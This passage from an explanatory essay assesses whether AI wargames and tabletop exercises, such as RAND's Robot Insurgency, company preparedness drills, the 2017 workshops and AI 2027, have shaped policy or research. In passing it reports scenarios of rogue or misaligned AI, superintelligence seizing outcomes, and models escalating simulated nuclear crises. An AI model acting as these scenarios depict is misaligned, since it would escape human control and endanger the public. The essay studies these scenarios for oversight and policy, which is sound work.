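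No law, budget or government plan appears to cite these RAND games as its source, but some measures resemble their recommendations. California requires companies to report AI catastrophes within 15 days, according to *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026), an opinion piece in The Progressive. The piece objects that no government body has the power to act on the reports. In Congress, a proposal to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026).

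Players in Robot Insurgency had asked for shutdown switches too, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. People have long wanted to be able to switch off dangerous machines, and legislators could have thought of it without a game. Stronger evidence would be a bill's sponsor mentioning an exercise, or a provision that solved an unusual problem the players had found. The British Treasury Committee's call for AI stress tests in finance is a different case, because the committee was asking for exercises to begin.

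### What the companies rehearse

Curi's article mainly describes how senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public and politicians to turn on them after a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected something like this within six to 12 months.

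OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear whether anyone at either company played an assigned role, so some of this work may have been ordinary contingency planning.

The planners expected Democrats to come out of the midterm elections stronger and to move quickly to shut down AI. They also thought a shutdown would be difficult because much of the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure, people could already download many capable models, and Congress might not understand the technology well enough to act.

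The main result so far seems to be a hurried effort by executives to educate members of Congress. The executives knew that no regulation could pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. The evidence for this change in behaviour comes from private accounts, and companies facing regulation would probably have lobbied anyway.

The Progressive's opinion piece calls for much the same preparation on behalf of the public, with legislation ready to pass when the opportunity comes. Legislators will have little time to write a law in the weeks after a disaster, so whoever has a draft ready will have an advantage. A company can legitimately contribute a draft, but it will be tempted to protect itself from blame. Congressional committees could rehearse the same aftermath with their own staff and compare the results with the companies' proposals.

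OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed development because of safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Nothing they have made public suggests that an exercise prompted that decision, though one might have helped them prepare for it.

### The 2017 workshop and later research

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of the Oxford workshop held a few days before the one in Arizona. It also looks like the research most closely connected to the Arizona workshop, since four of its contributors had been there and its acknowledgements name another participant, Subbarao Kambhampati.

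On the second day in Oxford, a smaller group agreed that someone should write a research agenda, and voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, then sent it to all participants for comment. CSER's *Bad Actors and AI* describes a plan to turn the results into a research agenda over the following months. The plan therefore existed four days before the Arizona workshop opened.

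The report also had a narrower subject, the deliberate use of AI to harm others' security with technology that existed or was plausible within five years. That excluded wars that escalate by accident, as well as the runaway scheduler and gradual disempowerment, which involve no malicious user. At least half of the Arizona scenarios were outside its scope.

An appendix to the report lists the Arizona workshop as another recent effort to red-team AI. It also includes questions about whether there are ways to get people to act on the lessons of red-team exercises, and what it would take to extend red-teaming or tabletop exercises to physical and political threats. The workshop may have influenced these questions, but it was one of several examples, along with DARPA's contest between hacking programs. The two projects shared people and concerns, but the report would almost certainly have appeared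 without the workshop.

Intelligence Rising has a similar history. Avin and the two researchers who first tried out the game with him had all attended the Oxford workshop, but of the three, only Avin was at the Arizona sessions. If either event encouraged them to start a game, it was more likely the Oxford workshop, but they could also have had the idea independently.

Research on market manipulation influenced the workshop, since Wellman had already presented Arb-Bot when he contributed the market scenario. His spoofing study with Wang, which could supply data for detecting manipulation, appeared in the same year as the workshop, but the behaviour it studied was already in the Arb-Bot slides.

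CSER's lesson about automated finance from the workshop was about regulation, not how to detect manipulation. The discussion might have encouraged Wellman to continue his research, but there is no public sign that it changed what he studied.

### How games contributed to *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* documents the link between games and research much better. It lists about 25 tabletop exercises among the sources for its forecast, along with trend extrapolation, experience at OpenAI, earlier forecasts and comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives the number of games as more than a dozen in one place and over 30 in another. The larger number may include games played after the forecast came out.

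The game begins in April 2027 of the forecast's timeline. An American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human, and China has stolen a copy. AI Futures Project starts there because it thinks its scenario no longer feels anything like a robust prediction after that point. It expects governments to consider extreme moves from then on, and players have to decide what those might be.

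For the period up to the end of 2026, the forecast relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. The games start later, so they can have contributed little to that part. They were more useful for the part in which governments and companies have to react to something unprecedented. This division is reasonable, because Green's tests suggested that role-play helps to predict people's decisions, and extending trends can't predict how a president would respond to the theft of a superhuman AI programmer.

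Most of the games finished with superintelligence, and every one included cyberattacks. In some, governments let the leading company take power, or China invaded Taiwan, and a few escalated to a world war. The AI followed human intentions in some games but not in others. The forecast has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which development slows. AI Futures Project could make their connection to the forecast clearer by publishing how many games ended in each way and which passages it changed because of the games.

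Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the games gave the writers new ideas or mostly helped them test the ones they had. The project says the exercises helped its thinking, which is good evidence that they mattered to the writers but not that the forecast is accurate.

The forecast drew on the games, and players now start from the forecast's situation and assumptions. If a new group reaches a similar ending, the shared starting point may be the reason, so the result should not count as independent support for the forecast.

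Several projects also involve the same people. AI Futures Project thanks Steven Adler, who played the rogue AI in the game described earlier, for reviewing the text. It also thanks Matt Chessen, who later co-wrote RAND's reports on Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift. There is nothing improper about this, but if RAND's exercises and *AI 2027* point to the same danger, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had never met.

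### From wargame to model test

Of the human exercises, the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game contributed most directly to technical research. Lamparth and colleagues used its scenario and its human players' results to compare experts with language models.

Other researchers built games specifically for models, including Payne's nuclear crises and the eight-nation simulation by Rivera and colleagues. These took the form of wargames but did not develop from earlier games with human players. Jensen and colleagues turned crisis decisions into a benchmark, a standard set of questions for testing any new model. A benchmark is easier to repeat than a full game, but it leaves out the long series of moves and responses in which a crisis can get worse.

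A result can reach the public with relevant details missing. An article on the website Transcend describes Payne's test as a tabletop exercise of the kind used to train military strategists, and stresses that the researchers did not tell the models to win at all costs. This description does not mention that the rules rewarded taking territory.

These studies have given researchers new ways to test models. No AI company appears to have announced that it changed a model because of these studies. A developer could run such a test before and after changing a model's training and publish both results, which would show whether the test had led to an improvement.

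### Why recommendations get stuck

Many results stay private. Curi had to rely partly on unnamed insiders to describe what the AI companies were planning, and two of the companies at the Army's exercise did not want the public to know they had attended. This secrecy prevents other organisations from acting on the lessons or checking whether anyone else did, though it may be necessary when players discuss weaknesses in real systems.

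The two workshops of February 2017 show that private discussion can still lead to a public report. The Oxford participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and their organisers published a long report a year later. The Arizona workshop had a public debate but apparently no final report. Part of the difference may be that the Oxford group had agreed to produce a document, and Brundage and Avin took responsibility for writing it.

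Many recommendations also have no organisation responsible for carrying them out. RAND paid for the domestic-unrest games itself, so no sponsor could push for a convenient result, but no agency had to respond either, because none had asked for advice. Better coordination between federal and state officials, for example, involves many organisations, and each can wait for another to begin. RAND proposes naming a clear lead for attacks that cross jurisdictions, but someone would still have to choose that lead.

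CISA and Army Cyber Command had fewer such problems because they could act on the lessons of their own exercises. But they already intended to act when they held those exercises. CISA was writing its playbook, and the Army had money ready for new tools. Exercises like these are more likely to lead to visible changes, partly because the changes are already under way. Independent organisers can use a game to question whether the plan makes sense at all, but they then have to persuade someone to listen.

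A government may also have reasons not to follow a recommendation. The European players hesitated to act against FlowGPT's developer because they had supported it, and real ministers might avoid paying for an independent evaluation that could embarrass a company they had backed. Giving the job of commissioning evaluations to a body that does not also promote the AI industry would reduce this conflict of interest.

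Officials who want to act may not stay in office long enough to do so. Easterly announced CISA's playbook and promised regular updates, but left the agency the same month, when the administration changed, leaving others to keep that promise. In RAND's unrest games, most of the players were in no position to carry out what they thought a government should do. They included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

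A written playbook can stay useful after the people who played have left, provided someone keeps it current. Organisers could name the office responsible for each recommendation and ask a year later what has been done about it. Smith and colleagues published the results of Robot Insurgency more than a year ago, so RAND could now ask the agencies whose staff took part whether they have a way to identify the source of such an attack, a plan for isolating data centres, or a back channel to China.
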